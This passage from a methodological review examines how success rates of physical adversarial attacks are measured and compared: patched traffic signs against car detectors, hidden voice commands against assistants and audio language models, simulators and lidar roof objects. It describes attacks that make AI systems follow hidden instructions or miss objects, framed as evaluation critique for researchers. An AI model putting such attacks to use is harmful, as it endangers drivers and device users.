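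Taking memory into account can reverse which attack looks better. Per image, SIB's hiding patch was about three times as successful as the same team's fake sign on the detector both were made for. By the new measures, the fake sign led 87.6% to 45.1% on that detector and 64.2% to 12.4% on others. Memory can also make an improvement irrelevant. A more elaborate fake sign design raised the success rate per image from under 70% to over 80%, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler design already worked at least once on almost every approach. The team did not try fake signs on the commercial cars, so the prediction that they would work well there is untested.

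Memory also doesn't fully explain the results for the cars. All six patches failed on car 1, which has no such memory, while the only function that any patch defeated, stop sign recognition in car 2, does have it. Wang and colleagues call memory a possible major factor, which seems right as an explanation of why success rates per image are too high. For these cars, it may matter more that their software differs from the detectors the team used to compute the patches.

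An attack that makes one sign look like another would need a different rule for success, which depends on which reading the car keeps. If the car keeps the first sign it recognises, only the far end of the approach counts. If later readings replace earlier ones, a false speed limit has to succeed near the sign.

### Which errors have to last

The problem extends beyond signs because driving software has several components that smooth over brief errors. Zhang and colleagues traced how errors travel from the sensors to the steering and brakes, and rated how long each kind must last to have an effect.

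| Error | How long it must last | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A real object disappears | Every image | Collision |
| A false object appears | Several images | Unnecessary braking |
| An object seems to shift sideways | Several images, until the tracking software follows the wrong path | Braking or collision |
| The software predicts another vehicle's movement wrongly | Every image | Braking or swerving |
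| False satellite signals shift the car's position | Continuously, growing from a small error | Leaving the road |

Tracking software, which follows objects from one image to the next, can hinder or help an attacker. It fills in brief gaps, so an object that vanishes from a few images stays on the car's internal map. But once a few displaced detections have put the object on a false path, the software can prolong the error by itself. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment on wrong predictions in which sustaining the error for six images was much harder than causing it in one.

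Two specialists rated each attack separately and then settled their differences, and 15 others commented. Under one of their rules, an attack must succeed in at least 90% of images to count as reliable in every image. The averages for RP2, SIB and FTE in the table above are all below 90%. Even an attack with a 90% success rate would rarely hide a sign from the car throughout a 45-image approach, unless the failures came in streaks or the car needed several clear images to react.

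### Ten attacked drives and ten ordinary ones

When the outcome is the vehicle's movement, experimenters also need to know how the vehicle moves without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues measured this in their tests of a small robot car that follows a track by camera. Each trial lasted 13 seconds, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. They ran ten trials of each attack and ten control trials with no attack.

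Both comparisons are useful. The first five seconds show whether the car was working properly on that trial. But by the time the attack starts, the car is on a different part of the track, where it might steer differently even without the attack. The same eight seconds of the control trials show whether it does.

Most of the attacks altered data inside the car's computer. In the only physical one, a projector cast false lane lines onto the track. The car's steering then deviated from its normal average by 0.274 on the software's steering scale, compared with 0.018 in the control trials. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.226 to 0.322, which is too narrow for ten trials with the reported spread. The usual formula gives about 0.18 to 0.36. Even 0.18 is ten times the control deviation, so the projected lines clearly affected the steering.

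Nguyen and colleagues also describe sham trials, in which they carried out the steps of an attack without the harmful change, but they don't report separate figures for these in their main results. For a projector attack, a good sham would be plain light of the same brightness. It would show whether the car was following the false lines or just reacting to a bright patch on the floor.

The team measured the size of the effect but did not define success. They acknowledge that a change in steering is only a stand-in for danger, because they did not record whether the car left its lane or hit anything. If they had counted lane departures, ten trials on each side would have been enough to detect a strong attack.

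## Can success rates from different rooms, devices and distances be compared?

Schönherr and colleagues played their attack signals in a lecture room, a meeting room and an office. The signals worked best in the lecture room, the most reverberant of the three. With a clear path between loudspeaker and microphone, the word error rate was 40.0% in the lecture room, 55.3% in the meeting room and 74.0% in the office. This surprised the team, because more reverberation had made the same kind of signal work less well in their laboratory.

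The distance between loudspeaker and microphone changed along with the room, according to coordinates in the paper's appendix. Each result below gives that distance, the word error rate and the number of successful signals out of 20.

| Room | Reverberation time | Clear path | Blocked path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture room, 77 m² | 0.80 seconds | 2.9 m: 40.0%, 2 | 1.9 m: 71.3%, 0 |
| Meeting room, 38 m² | 0.74 seconds | 1.9 m: 55.3%, 1 | 1.4 m: 62.0%, 0 |
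| Office, 31 m² | 0.64 seconds | 3.7 m: 74.0%, 1 | 4.3 m: 82.7%, 1 |

The office had the longest distance and the worst results, so distance may explain part of the gap. It cannot explain the whole gap, because the loudspeaker was a metre farther away in the lecture room than in the meeting room. The rooms also differed in size, furniture and probably background noise, and three results are too few to separate the effects of these differences. The success counts of 2, 1 and 1 out of 20 add little, since differences that small could easily be due to chance.

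Comparing the lecture room with the laboratory comes closer to isolating the effect of the room, because the distances were almost equal. The same version of the attack had a word error rate of 68.7% in the laboratory, at 3.0 metres and with a reverberation time of 0.65 seconds, and 40.0% in the lecture room, at 2.9 metres and 0.80 seconds. Reverberation time alone is therefore a poor guide to how difficult a room is for an attack. It describes how quickly sound fades, but not how loud the echoes are compared with the direct sound, which also depends on the distance and the size of the room.

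The blocked-path results have the same problem, because each combines the effect of the obstacle with that of a new loudspeaker position. In the lecture room and the meeting room, the team moved the loudspeaker closer to the microphone and put it on the floor under a table. In the office, they moved it farther away, outside the room, and left the door open. The word error rate rose by 31, 7 and 9 percentage points, respectively.

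### Distance changes several things at once

Schönherr and colleagues also varied the distance in the laboratory from 1 to 6 metres, keeping the reverberation time at 0.42 seconds. The word error rate generally rose with distance, but not steadily. When the attack limited its added noise to parts of the sound that people hear poorly, the rate rose more slowly beyond about 2 metres. Without that limit, the rate fell at the longer distances.

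Room acoustics offers a likely reason for the slower rise. Direct sound loses 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, while the echoes are about equally loud throughout a room. Acousticians call the distance at which the two are equally strong the critical distance. In metres, it is roughly

critical distance = 0.057 · √(V/T60)

where V is the volume of the room in cubic metres. The laboratory measured about 8 by 7 by 2.8 metres, so its critical distance was about 1.1 metres for a loudspeaker that radiates equally in all directions. Well beyond that point, the microphone receives mostly echoes, and moving the loudspeaker farther away changes the mixture less and less. The formula does not explain why the rate fell for the other version. Each position has its own impulse response, so some of the distant positions may simply have suited the signals better.

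In *ALIF*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested an attack at different distances in two rooms. The attack distorts synthetic speech so that people struggle to understand it but a speech recogniser can still transcribe it. They played seven commands to each of two assistants, an Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana, through each of three loudspeakers. Combining the assistants and loudspeakers gives 42 results for each room and distance.

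| Distance | Average sound level | Bedroom | Meeting room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 75 dB | 34 of 42 (81%) | 27 of 42 (64%) |
| 30 cm | 69 dB | 26 of 42 (62%) | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| 50 cm | 64 dB | 24 of 42 (57%) | 24 of 42 (57%) |
| 1 m | 60 dB | 25 of 42 (60%) | 11 of 42 (26%) |
| 2 m | 56 dB | 18 of 42 (43%) | 7 of 42 (17%) |

At 30 and 50 centimetres, the totals for the two rooms are identical. At 1 metre, the attack succeeded more than twice as often in the bedroom. The sound was equally loud in both rooms at that distance, so loudness does not explain the difference, and Cheng and colleagues suspect the stronger reverberation of the meeting room. An experimenter who tested only at 50 centimetres would have concluded that the room made no difference. No fixed correction could convert a rate from one of these rooms into a rate for the other, because the size of the correction depends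 on the distance. (The 42 results come from at most 14 signals, so they are less precise than 42 independent ones.)

Moving the loudspeaker from 15 centimetres to 2 metres also made the attack about 18 decibels quieter at the device. An attacker could compensate by turning up the volume, but this would increase the risk of being noticed. To test noise separately, Cheng and colleagues added white noise to the room. Across the two assistants, 11 of 14 commands worked when the attack was about 25 decibels louder than the noise, 6 when it was 13 decibels louder and 5 when it was 3 decibels louder.

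Conditions can differ greatly between tests at the same distance. At 2 metres, the attack reached the device at about 56 decibels. For *Devil's Whisper*, Chen and colleagues measured background noise of about 50 decibels in their meeting rooms, where the same sound would have been only about 6 decibels louder.

### What "works up to 2 metres" means

A maximum distance is the farthest point at which an experimenter saw an attack succeed, usually with the best signal, so it doesn't give the success rate at that distance.

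In *Devil's Whisper*, the maximum distance of 2 metres comes from one command, "Echo, turn off the light". In the main test, this command worked on 28 of 30 plays (93%), the second-highest rate of the ten Echo commands. Chen and colleagues tested the Echo at distances from 5 centimetres to 2 metres but did not report the distance for each command. The 30 plays may all have been much closer than 2 metres, so 93% can't be taken as the success rate at that distance. For Cortana, the maximum was 50 centimetres, with the command that had the highest success rate on that assistant. When the team compared their attack with other methods, they kept the loudspeaker within 5 to 15 centimetres of the device.

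The maximum distance reported for an attack also tends to grow with the number of attempts. If a signal works on one play in 20 at 2 metres, an experimenter who plays it 30 times there has a 79% chance of at least one success. One who plays it five times has only a 23% chance, and may report a shorter maximum distance for the same signal.

Cheng and colleagues write that their attack still succeeds more than 50% of the time at 2 metres. They tested 12 combinations of room, loudspeaker and assistant at that distance, with seven commands each. Only two combinations exceeded 50%, both with four successes out of seven, and the overall rate was 25 of 84, or 30%. Each command changes a combination's rate by 14 percentage points, so one fewer success would have put either of those two at 43%, below the claimed rate. The 95% Wilson interval for four out of seven is 25% to 84%.

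These counts probably include every command that worked at least once in ten plays. Cheng and colleagues state that rule for an earlier test on the same assistants, and the results at 15 centimetres match that test exactly. If so, a rate of 30% at 2 metres would mean that 30% of commands worked at least once, and the share of plays that worked could be much lower.

An attack can also fail at one distance and succeed farther away. When Liu and colleagues played a hidden instruction in a foreign language to three models, one followed it at 2, 4 and 5 metres but not at 3. Saying that the attack "works up to 5 metres" is correct, but it suggests that the attack also works at every shorter distance.

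### Loudspeakers and microphones

Cheng and colleagues conclude that their attack performed similarly on all three loudspeakers, with one exception in the meeting room, but that exception was large. Across all five distances and both assistants, the attack succeeded 43, 44 and 40 times out of 70 in the bedroom on the Edifier, Marshall and JBL loudspeakers respectively. In the meeting room, it succeeded 41, 36 and 18 times. Testing only in the bedroom would have suggested that the choice of loudspeaker hardly mattered.

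The JBL was 3 or 4 decibels quieter than the others at 15 centimetres in the meeting room, which may have contributed to its lower success rate. But at 50 centimetres it was as loud as the Marshall and still succeeded with only 4 of 14 commands, compared with the Marshall's 9.

Results in *Devil's Whisper* suggest that changing the equipment can greatly raise one signal's success rate and leave another's unchanged. Chen and colleagues tested ten commands on both Google Assistant, running on a phone, and a Google Home Mini. For five of the commands, the reported distortion of the song is the same in both tests, so the team probably played the same signals.

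| Command | Google Assistant, of 30 plays | Google Home, of 30 plays |
|---|---|---|
| "Play music" | 8 | 28 |
| "Take a picture" | 5 | 24 |
| "Open YouTube" | 4 | 22 |
| "Turn off the light" | 16 | 15 |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 19 | 18 |

Three signals succeeded 18 to 20 more times on the Google Home, while the other two each succeeded one time fewer. The tests used different microphones, loudspeakers and playback devices, and Google may have run different recognition software on the two products. Any of these differences could have caused the change. None of the five signals worked about twice as well on the Google Home, even though total successes roughly doubled, from 52 to 107 out of 150.

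Experimenters sometimes change the place and the loudspeaker together. *PhantomSound* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested short sounds that alter a person's command while the person is speaking. It used a monitor's built-in loudspeaker in an apartment, a small home loudspeaker in a laboratory and a phone outdoors. These tests cover varied conditions, but if the results differed, nobody could tell whether the place or the loudspeaker caused the difference. Testing all three loudspeakers in all three places would have separated the two effects, but it would have required three times as many tests.

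### How angle affects an average

Liu and colleagues measured how angle affects the success of hidden instructions that overlap with a user's speech. They kept the distance at 0.5 metres and moved the sound source around the device in steps of 15 degrees, from directly in front to 90 degrees. They tested ten kinds of attack and repeated each configuration 20 times. The average success rate fell from 69% in front to 28% at 90 degrees.

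The user's speech and the hidden instruction were mixed into one recording, so both apparently came from the same direction. In a real attack, the user might stay in front of the device while the attacker stood to the side. The microphone could then pick up the user's voice more strongly than the hidden instruction, so the real decline might be steeper.

The team plotted the average success rate with a band from the lowest to the highest. At 90 degrees, the top of the band was around 50%. The band covers different combinations of model and attack, so some combinations still worked fairly well from the side. The band does not show how much one combination's result would vary if someone repeated the experiment. With 20 repeats, a success rate of 50% has a 95% interval of 30% to 70%.

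The band also doesn't show which combination was best, or whether the same one was best at every angle. Its edges depend on the number of combinations too, because the highest of many results is often partly luck. If every combination had a true success rate of 28%, each would have about a 3% chance of succeeding in at least ten of 20 repeats. With 30 such combinations, the chance that at least one would do so is 60%. In this study, much of the spread is probably real, since the average success rates of the ten attacks ranged from 6% to 82% when the team supplied the audio as files.

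An average over such different attacks can also have a misleading slope. Suppose the success rate falls from 80% to 10% for half the attacks as the angle grows, and stays at 60% for the other half. The average then falls from 70% to 35%, which matches neither group. Liu and colleagues found such a difference in their distance test, which they also plotted as an average and a band. Attacks that used inaudible sound weakened more with distance than instructions spoken quickly, in dialect or in a foreign language. They do not state how often they repeated each configuration in that test.

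The average of 69% is also higher than the 49% that the same ten attacks achieved as files. The room tests used a different selection of models from the eleven in the file tests, which is a more likely explanation than the attacks becoming stronger when played through the air.

### Playing the ordinary command from the same place

An attack may fail at 3 metres because its signal is too weak or because the device cannot recognise any speech from that position. Experimenters can tell which by using a plain-speech control, playing the ordinary spoken command from the same position, through the same loudspeaker and at the same volume. If the device responds to the plain command but not to the attack, the failure is due to the attack. If it responds to neither, that position is a poor place to test the attack.

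The control can also help show how much of a decline is due to the position. Suppose an attack works on six of ten plays at 15 centimetres and two of ten at 3 metres, while the plain command goes from ten of ten to four of ten. The attack's success rate has fallen by two thirds, but the plain command's has fallen by more than half, so most of the decline is probably due to the position.

In *Devil's Whisper*, the plain commands worked on every play, but Chen and colleagues played them only at the close range of their comparison test, so the 2-metre result has no baseline. Schönherr and colleagues report no plain-speech result for their three rooms, so some of the 74.0% word error rate in the office may reflect the difficulty Kaldi would have had with any speech there. Cheng and colleagues also report no plain-speech result alongside their distance results.

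A more demanding control tests whether the computation behind an attack makes it more successful. Chen and colleagues mixed the plain command into the same song, at a volume that altered the song about as much as their attack did. Across eight commands, the attack worked on 46 of 80 plays and the simple mixture on nine. All nine successes came from one command, "Okay Google, take a picture", which worked on nine of ten plays with the mixture and five of ten with the attack. The room, the equipment and the distortion were practically the same for both, so the attack's overall advantage is due to the attack itself.

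### When the recogniser changes

Even an identical setup can give different results a few months later. In January 2019, Chen and colleagues found signals for seven commands that worked on Apple's Siri, but by July the signals had stopped working. The team then tried eight recordings, each a plain command mixed with a song, and only one worked. They concluded that Apple might have changed Siri to ignore speech with music in the background. If so, the attack failed because of a change that also affected ordinary speech over music, and a new attack hidden in birdsong might have worked. Testing plain speech without music would have helped rule out the phone and the room as the cause.

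Manufacturers can update their recognisers without announcing it, so the date of a test is part of its conditions. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect using files, so the room could not have affected the results. On 1 October 2022, they collected between 50 and 100 working signals for each of four online transcription services. Three months later, all of the signals for Amazon's service still worked, as did 94% of those for Tencent's, 92% for Microsoft's and 74% for iFLYTEK's. These rates did not change in three further tests over the next 15 days. This suggests that the services responded consistently to each file, so the earlier losses were probably due to updates rather than chance.

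Averages can hide changes of this kind. Chen and colleagues tested the same eight commands in July and October 2019, with some changes of phone, loudspeaker and distance. The overall success rate was 58% in July (46 of 80 plays) and 59% in October (141 of 240). But "play music" on the Google Home succeeded much more often in October. The changes for the other seven commands could be due to chance, even the fall from 70% to 37% for "Echo, turn off the computer".

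### Which rates can be compared

Three of the studies report success rates of 68% or 69%, but they were measuring different things.

| Study | Rate | What the rate counts | How the audio reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 69.2% | Commands that worked at least once in ten plays, averaged over two assistants with the best settings | Loudspeaker at 15 cm |
| Liu and colleagues | 69% | Runs in which the model followed a hidden instruction, averaged over models and ten attacks | Source at 0.5 m, directly in front |
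| Guo and colleagues | 68% | Attempts to turn a spoken command into a chosen one | Files sent to online services |

These numbers provide no evidence that the three attacks are equally strong. Even two studies that count commands may use different rules. A command in *Devil's Whisper* had to work at least twice in 30 plays, while Cheng and colleagues required one success in ten. A signal that works on 10% of plays has an 82% chance of meeting the first standard and a 65% chance of meeting the second. *Devil's Whisper* would therefore report a higher rate for such signals, because the 20 extra plays more than make up for the extra success required.

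The choice of denominator can matter just as much. Cheng and colleagues apparently report the same Cortana result as both 7 of 12 commands (58%) and 7 of 7 (100%). The 12 include five commands for which they had found no signal that worked as a file. The 100% figure is suitable for studying how distance affects working signals, but only the 58% figure reflects how often the method succeeds from start to finish.

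Authors often list success rates from different setups side by side anyway. When Guo and colleagues compare targeted attacks, they list 68% for their own and 100% for *Devil's Whisper*, whose signals worked for only four of ten commands on Amazon's transcription service. The comparison is mainly about how many queries each attack needs, but a reader could easily take it as a ranking. Comparing rates from simulated rooms with measured ones is no safer. Ettenhofer and colleagues found that a simulated success rate of 86% fell to zero in an office.

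Attacks tested side by side in one setup can be compared if the experimenters use the same rule for success and do not select one attack's signals more generously than the other's. The result applies only to that setup, because the difference between two success rates can change from one room to another. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, commands succeeded 75% of the time against Cortana and 46% against the Echo in the bedroom, but 50% and 41% in the meeting room. These figures do not show which assistant is more secure, because the signals used against each were different.

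Two attacks from different papers can be compared indirectly if both teams tested the same third attack in their own rooms. But the Google results above show that changing the equipment can affect one signal and not another, so an indirect comparison is weaker evidence than playing both attacks in the same setup.

A shared benchmark would help only if it standardized the playback as well as the audio. In 2026, Liu and colleagues released code and materials for AudioAgentSecurity, a benchmark with 2,160 attack recordings and eight kinds of task. Other researchers can use it to compare models on the same files. It does not standardize the loudspeaker, the room or the positions, so two laboratories that played those files aloud could still get very different rates.

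Independent replication would show how large such differences are. Wang and colleagues rebuilt three attacks on traffic signs and tested them on commercial cars. Speech attacks need similar work. Chen and colleagues thank two members of another research group for their efforts to reproduce the results of *Devil's Whisper* but do not say whether those efforts succeeded.

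## Does success from one viewpoint or in a simulator predict success elsewhere?

A camera can see a patched sign from thousands of positions and in any light, so researchers test a patch from a few viewpoints or in a simulation. The results have often failed to hold elsewhere when researchers have checked.

### One vase in twenty conditions

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, tested patches in a scene with almost no uncontrolled variation. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, they pointed a fixed camera at a green vase through a sheet of Plexiglas and stuck two-inch patches to the sheet. Three were adversarial patches meant to stop the object detector YOLOv2 from finding vases, and the fourth was a plain square of white office paper.

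They put the vase at five distances behind the sheet, from 1 to 20 inches, with the patch either in the centre or slightly to the right, and lit the scene with a halogen or an LED bulb. This gave 20 conditions, and they took 500 frames of each patch in each one. They also filmed the vase with no patch, but only in the central position, and used those ten recordings as the baseline for the other position too. Their score for a patch is

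score = average over all conditions of (detection rate without the patch − detection rate with it)

A patch scores 1 if the detector always finds the bare vase and never finds the patched one. A negative score means the patch helped the detector. The table gives the results, using the paper's names for the patches and detection rates calculated from the paper's published counts.

| In front of the vase | Average detection rate | Score |
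|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.7% | 0 |
| Composite patch | 24.1% | 0.536 |
| ImageNet (CxO) patch | 35.3% | 0.424 |
| White paper | 53.6% | 0.241 |
| ImageNet (O) patch | 64.2% | 0.135 |

White paper outperformed one of the adversarial patches, ImageNet (O), hiding the vase more often in 12 conditions, equally often in seven and less often in one. Any patch covers part of the vase, and at the longer distances most of it, so white paper is a stricter baseline than no patch. Measured against white paper, the best patch scores about 0.30 instead of 0.54, so covering the vase accounts for nearly half of its apparent effect.

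The detector sometimes missed the vase even without a patch. At 1 inch under the LED bulb, it missed the bare vase in all 500 frames but found it in all 500 frames with white paper in front, so the white paper scored −1 in that condition. Because the detector missed the bare vase in 22.3% of baseline frames, a patch that hid the vase in every frame of the experiment would have scored only 0.777. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero acknowledge that a low score may reflect a poor detector as well as a poor patch.

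Subtracting the baseline corrects the size of an effect, but it could not change the ranking here because every patch had the same baseline. The method of counting detections also affected the scores. In one condition, the detector marked the vase twice in nearly every frame, which gave the ImageNet (CxO) patch 955 detections in 500 frames. Counting each frame once would raise that patch's score from 0.424 to about 0.47.

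### Five hundred frames of a still scene

The experiment produced 45,000 frames but far fewer independent observations. The camera, its focus and exposure, the vase and the patch all stayed fixed during the 500 frames taken for each condition, so those frames could differ in little except sensor noise. In 53 of the 80 conditions with a patch, the detector made exactly 0 or 500 detections, so the 499 frames after the first added almost no information.

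If each condition counts as a cluster, the 10,000 frames of the Composite patch amount to about 25 independent observations under the formula for clustered runs. The true number may be even lower, because the experimenters left each patch in place while they changed the bulb and so mounted it only ten times, once per distance and position.

Recording many frames is useful when the detector is close to its threshold. With the Composite patch to the right of centre, 10 inches from the vase and under the halogen bulb, the detector found the vase in 206 of 500 frames. That gives a precise rate for this exact arrangement, but remounting the patch a millimetre to the left might have changed the count to 0 or 500.

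*Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* also reports that none of the four scores differed significantly from zero, with p-values from 0.219 to 0.969. These tests seem to understate the evidence, because their results are hard to reconcile with the published counts. If each mounting is one observation, the Composite patch has an average score of 0.54 with a standard error of 0.13, which puts it about four standard errors above zero.

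### Mapping where a patch works

Twenty conditions are too few to show where a patch stops working. Yuan and Zhang built AdvScene (May 2026) to map this in more detail. They call the set of conditions in which a fixed patch works its operational envelope:

envelope = {θ : the attack succeeds under condition θ}

Here θ stands for the camera's distance and angle from the object, the direction in which it points, and settings such as zoom.

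To estimate the envelope, they photograph a real scene from many sides and build a three-dimensional computer model of it. They attach a patch computed for one view to the object's surface in the model, then render images from other positions, keeping the patch fixed as a printed one would be.

The definition treats each condition as a success or a failure, but near the edge of an envelope the same patch may work on one image and fail on the next. Yuan and Zhang instead report success rates for groups of similar conditions. Drawing a boundary then requires choosing a minimum rate, and an envelope drawn at 50% will be larger than one drawn at 90%.

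They checked the method in seven real scenes, each with one object: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They printed each patch, attached it to the object and took about 305 photographs per scene. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the model from the same place. They also tried a simpler method that was common in earlier work. It stretches a flat picture of the patch to fit the view and pastes it onto the image.

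The attacks targeted an image classifier and succeeded when it gave the object the attacker's chosen label. The printed patches succeeded in 45.26% of photographs, compared with predictions of 45.96% from AdvScene and 51.72% from the flat method. Yuan and Zhang define agreement as 100% minus the difference between two success rates, which gives 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for the flat method.

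These percentages compare averages, so they do not mean that AdvScene predicted the outcome correctly for 99.30% of photographs. If a real patch worked in half of all images and the simulation predicted success only in the other half, the agreement would still be 100%. The results by distance and viewing angle are more informative.

| Distance and angle | Printed patch | AdvScene | Flat method |
|---|---|---|---|
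| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m, 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m, under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1 to 3 m, 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1 to 3 m, over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m, 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |

For close-up side views, the flat method predicted success in 60% of images, but the real patch almost never worked. The method's overall figure looks respectable only because it underestimated success elsewhere, which offset this overestimate. Its predictions were off by an average of 19 percentage points across the eight rows, compared with six for AdvScene.

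AdvScene's errors were largest beyond 3 metres, where it greatly overestimated attack success and the flat method was more accurate. Yuan and Zhang suggest that the object fills fewer pixels at that range, so small errors in the model matter more. They therefore rely mainly on their results for near and medium distances. Drivers usually see road signs from much farther than 3 metres, so the check offers little support for predictions about attacks in traffic.

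Yuan and Zhang then applied the method to 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. Attacks meant to produce a particular wrong label worked best near the chosen view, and their success dropped sharply as the camera moved or turned away. Attacks meant only to hide the object or cause any error worked over a wider range of views, but they also weakened away from the chosen view. Rolling the camera around its own axis made less difference because the patch kept nearly the same shape and size in the image.

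In the driving scenes, the envelopes were lopsided. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so the sign can turn edge-on when the camera moves one way but not the other. Two detectors also had different envelopes for the same scenes. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles. Patches computed without allowing for viewpoint changes hardly worked at all outside the chosen view.

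The maps still don't show what happens when several properties of the view change at once. For each scene, Yuan and Zhang varied nine properties, with 91 values of each and three versions of every image. That makes 2,457 images, exactly the number they report, so they changed one property at a time. A patch that works at a longer distance or at a wider angle may fail when both change together.

### Street photographs and drawn signs

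*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) digitally adds patches to 14,651 traffic signs in existing street photographs, matching each sign's angle and lighting. The signs, streets and weather are real, but each photograph has a fixed viewpoint, so the collection cannot show how a patch performs as a car approaches a sign.

The team checked how realistic its drawings were by photographing 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch. This check compared the position and colour of the patches, whereas AdvScene's compared success rates. A realistic drawing can still affect a detector differently from the printed patch.

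Hingun and colleagues compared their photographs with a simpler test, common in earlier research, that pastes one drawn sign onto many backgrounds. They used six detectors, three of them trained to resist patches. The table gives the success rates for a patch of 10 by 10 inches, counting only signs that the detector found without a patch.

| Detector | Drawn signs | Photographed signs |
|---|---|---|
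| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, trained to resist | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF, trained to resist | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| DINO, trained to resist | 22.6% | 0.1% |

The simple test exaggerated success for every detector, but not by a constant factor that a researcher could correct for. On drawn signs, ordinary Faster R-CNN and the resistant YOLOF looked equally vulnerable. On photographs, the attack worked three times as often against Faster R-CNN as against YOLOF. Hingun and colleagues also compared types of sign and found no clear relationship between success on drawn signs and success on photographs.

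Part of the gap may have arisen because each test used a separately computed set of patches. But patches made on the drawn signs also did poorly on photographs, succeeding only 12.2% of the time against the resistant YOLOF. Lighting explains some of the failure, since leaving out the realistic lighting raised the success rate by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

### Driving simulators

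Researchers can control conditions more closely in a simulator than on real streets, but the scenes are artificial. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used the driving simulator CARLA to compare 23 attacks on 48 detectors. Its main tests used 7,200 generated images per attack, covering ten kinds of weather, five distances and 16 camera angles. It tested every attack in the same scenes and light, which is nearly impossible to arrange outdoors. It also tested unaltered objects and objects with a random pattern.

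The success rate here is the relative fall in a detection score, so it is negative when the score rises. This happened with some detectors, which found people wearing a patch more easily than people without one.

Many attacks did worse in this benchmark than in the papers that introduced them. To find out why, Lian and colleagues removed rain, snow, fog, night and long distances. The ACTIVE attack then almost exactly reproduced its original result, lowering YOLOv7's detection score from 93 to 41, while a random pattern lowered it to 85. Over the full range of conditions, ACTIVE did little better than the random pattern. It lowered YOLOv7's average precision from 91 to 76, and the random pattern lowered it to 77. The appendix does not name the score used in the narrower test, so the drops may not be exactly comparable.

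The benchmark has no comparable test with printed patches. Lian and colleagues ask readers to pick the simulated pictures out of a set, then reveal that all of them are simulated. This shows that the images can fool people, but a detector may react to details that people overlook. Tests of patched signs on commercial cars showed that changing the detector can matter as much as changing the scene.

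*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that a simulator may be good enough for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing what its sensors perceive. Participants said that even newer reconstruction methods struggle with materials and reflections. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that repeating the same simulated test sometimes gives a different outcome, which makes it harder to measure how far the simulator departs from reality.

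Matched tests can directly measure the difference between simulated and real-world results. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes hundreds of driving tests with the same road layouts and obstacles in a simulator, in two partly simulated setups and in the real world. The same design would work for testing attacks, with a printed patch on the real obstacle and a digital copy on the simulated one.

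### Objects that hide a car from lidar

Lidar attacks are even harder to compare, because laser scanners differ and few teams publish their code. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard test that does not depend on a particular device. The test is for attacks that place an object on a car's roof to stop lidar software from detecting the car. The team computes the object's shape, inserts the object into recorded lidar scans and tests it on scans from the CARLA simulator. The baseline is a plain sphere on the roof.

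The success rate is the relative drop in a detection score, as in *PADetBench*. For two of the five detectors, the computed shape lost its advantage when the team switched from recorded to simulated scans.

| Detector | Scans | Plain sphere | Best computed shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | Recorded | 21.5% | 32.0% |
| PV-RCNN | Simulated | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| SECOND | Recorded | 9.6% | 17.5% |
| SECOND | Simulated | 47.0% | 46.1% |

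The attack's success rates rose in the simulated scans, but the sphere's rose even more. Almost any object on the roof confused the detectors in these scans, and the computed shape added nothing, so the higher rates are not good evidence that the attack transfers well.

The sphere's effect also depended on noise. In a simulated scene where a car cuts into the lane, the sphere lowered another detector's score by 5% without added noise and by 44% with it. A researcher who tested only the computed shape would have attributed much of that drop to the shape itself.

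Cheng, Zhang and colleagues also 3D-printed an object and showed that it worked on a small car in front of a real lidar. They left physical tests out of their standard procedure because of the cost, complexity and lack of common setups. They also set the reflectivity of every point to zero, since scanners record it differently. This makes comparisons fairer but removes a difference that could decide whether an attack works on a particular scanner. They conclude that simulation can be an effective stand-in for physical tests, but one demonstration shows only that an attack can transfer, not how often it does.

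### How weighting can reverse a ranking

Any average over a range of conditions depends on which conditions the researchers sample and how much weight each one gets. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 experiments for each combination of distance and angle, which is more than many studies. The patch was strongest in those experiments at 1 to 1.5 metres, which the paper calls moderate distances, but a driver needs to detect a pedestrian from much farther away.

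The weights given to different viewpoints can change which attack looks better, even when the measurements are the same. Suppose patch A hides a stop sign better from far away and patch B hides it better close up. If a car approaches at a constant 10 metres per second, its camera takes as many images between 40 and 20 metres from the sign as in the last 20 metres. If the car instead brakes evenly to a stop over the last 20 metres, it spends two seconds in the far stretch and four in the near one, so two thirds of its images come from the near stretch.

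| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate from 40 to 20 m | 90% | 50% |
| Success rate from 20 to 0 m | 30% | 60% |
| Average at constant speed | 60% | 55% |
| Average when braking | 50% | 57% |

Both averages are reasonable, and they rank the patches differently. The same thing happens in Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's results. The Composite patch averages higher than ImageNet (CxO) over all five distances (0.536 to 0.424) but lower over the three longest (0.730 to 0.766). Weighting all tested conditions equally does not avoid the problem, because the average still depends on which distances the experimenters chose.

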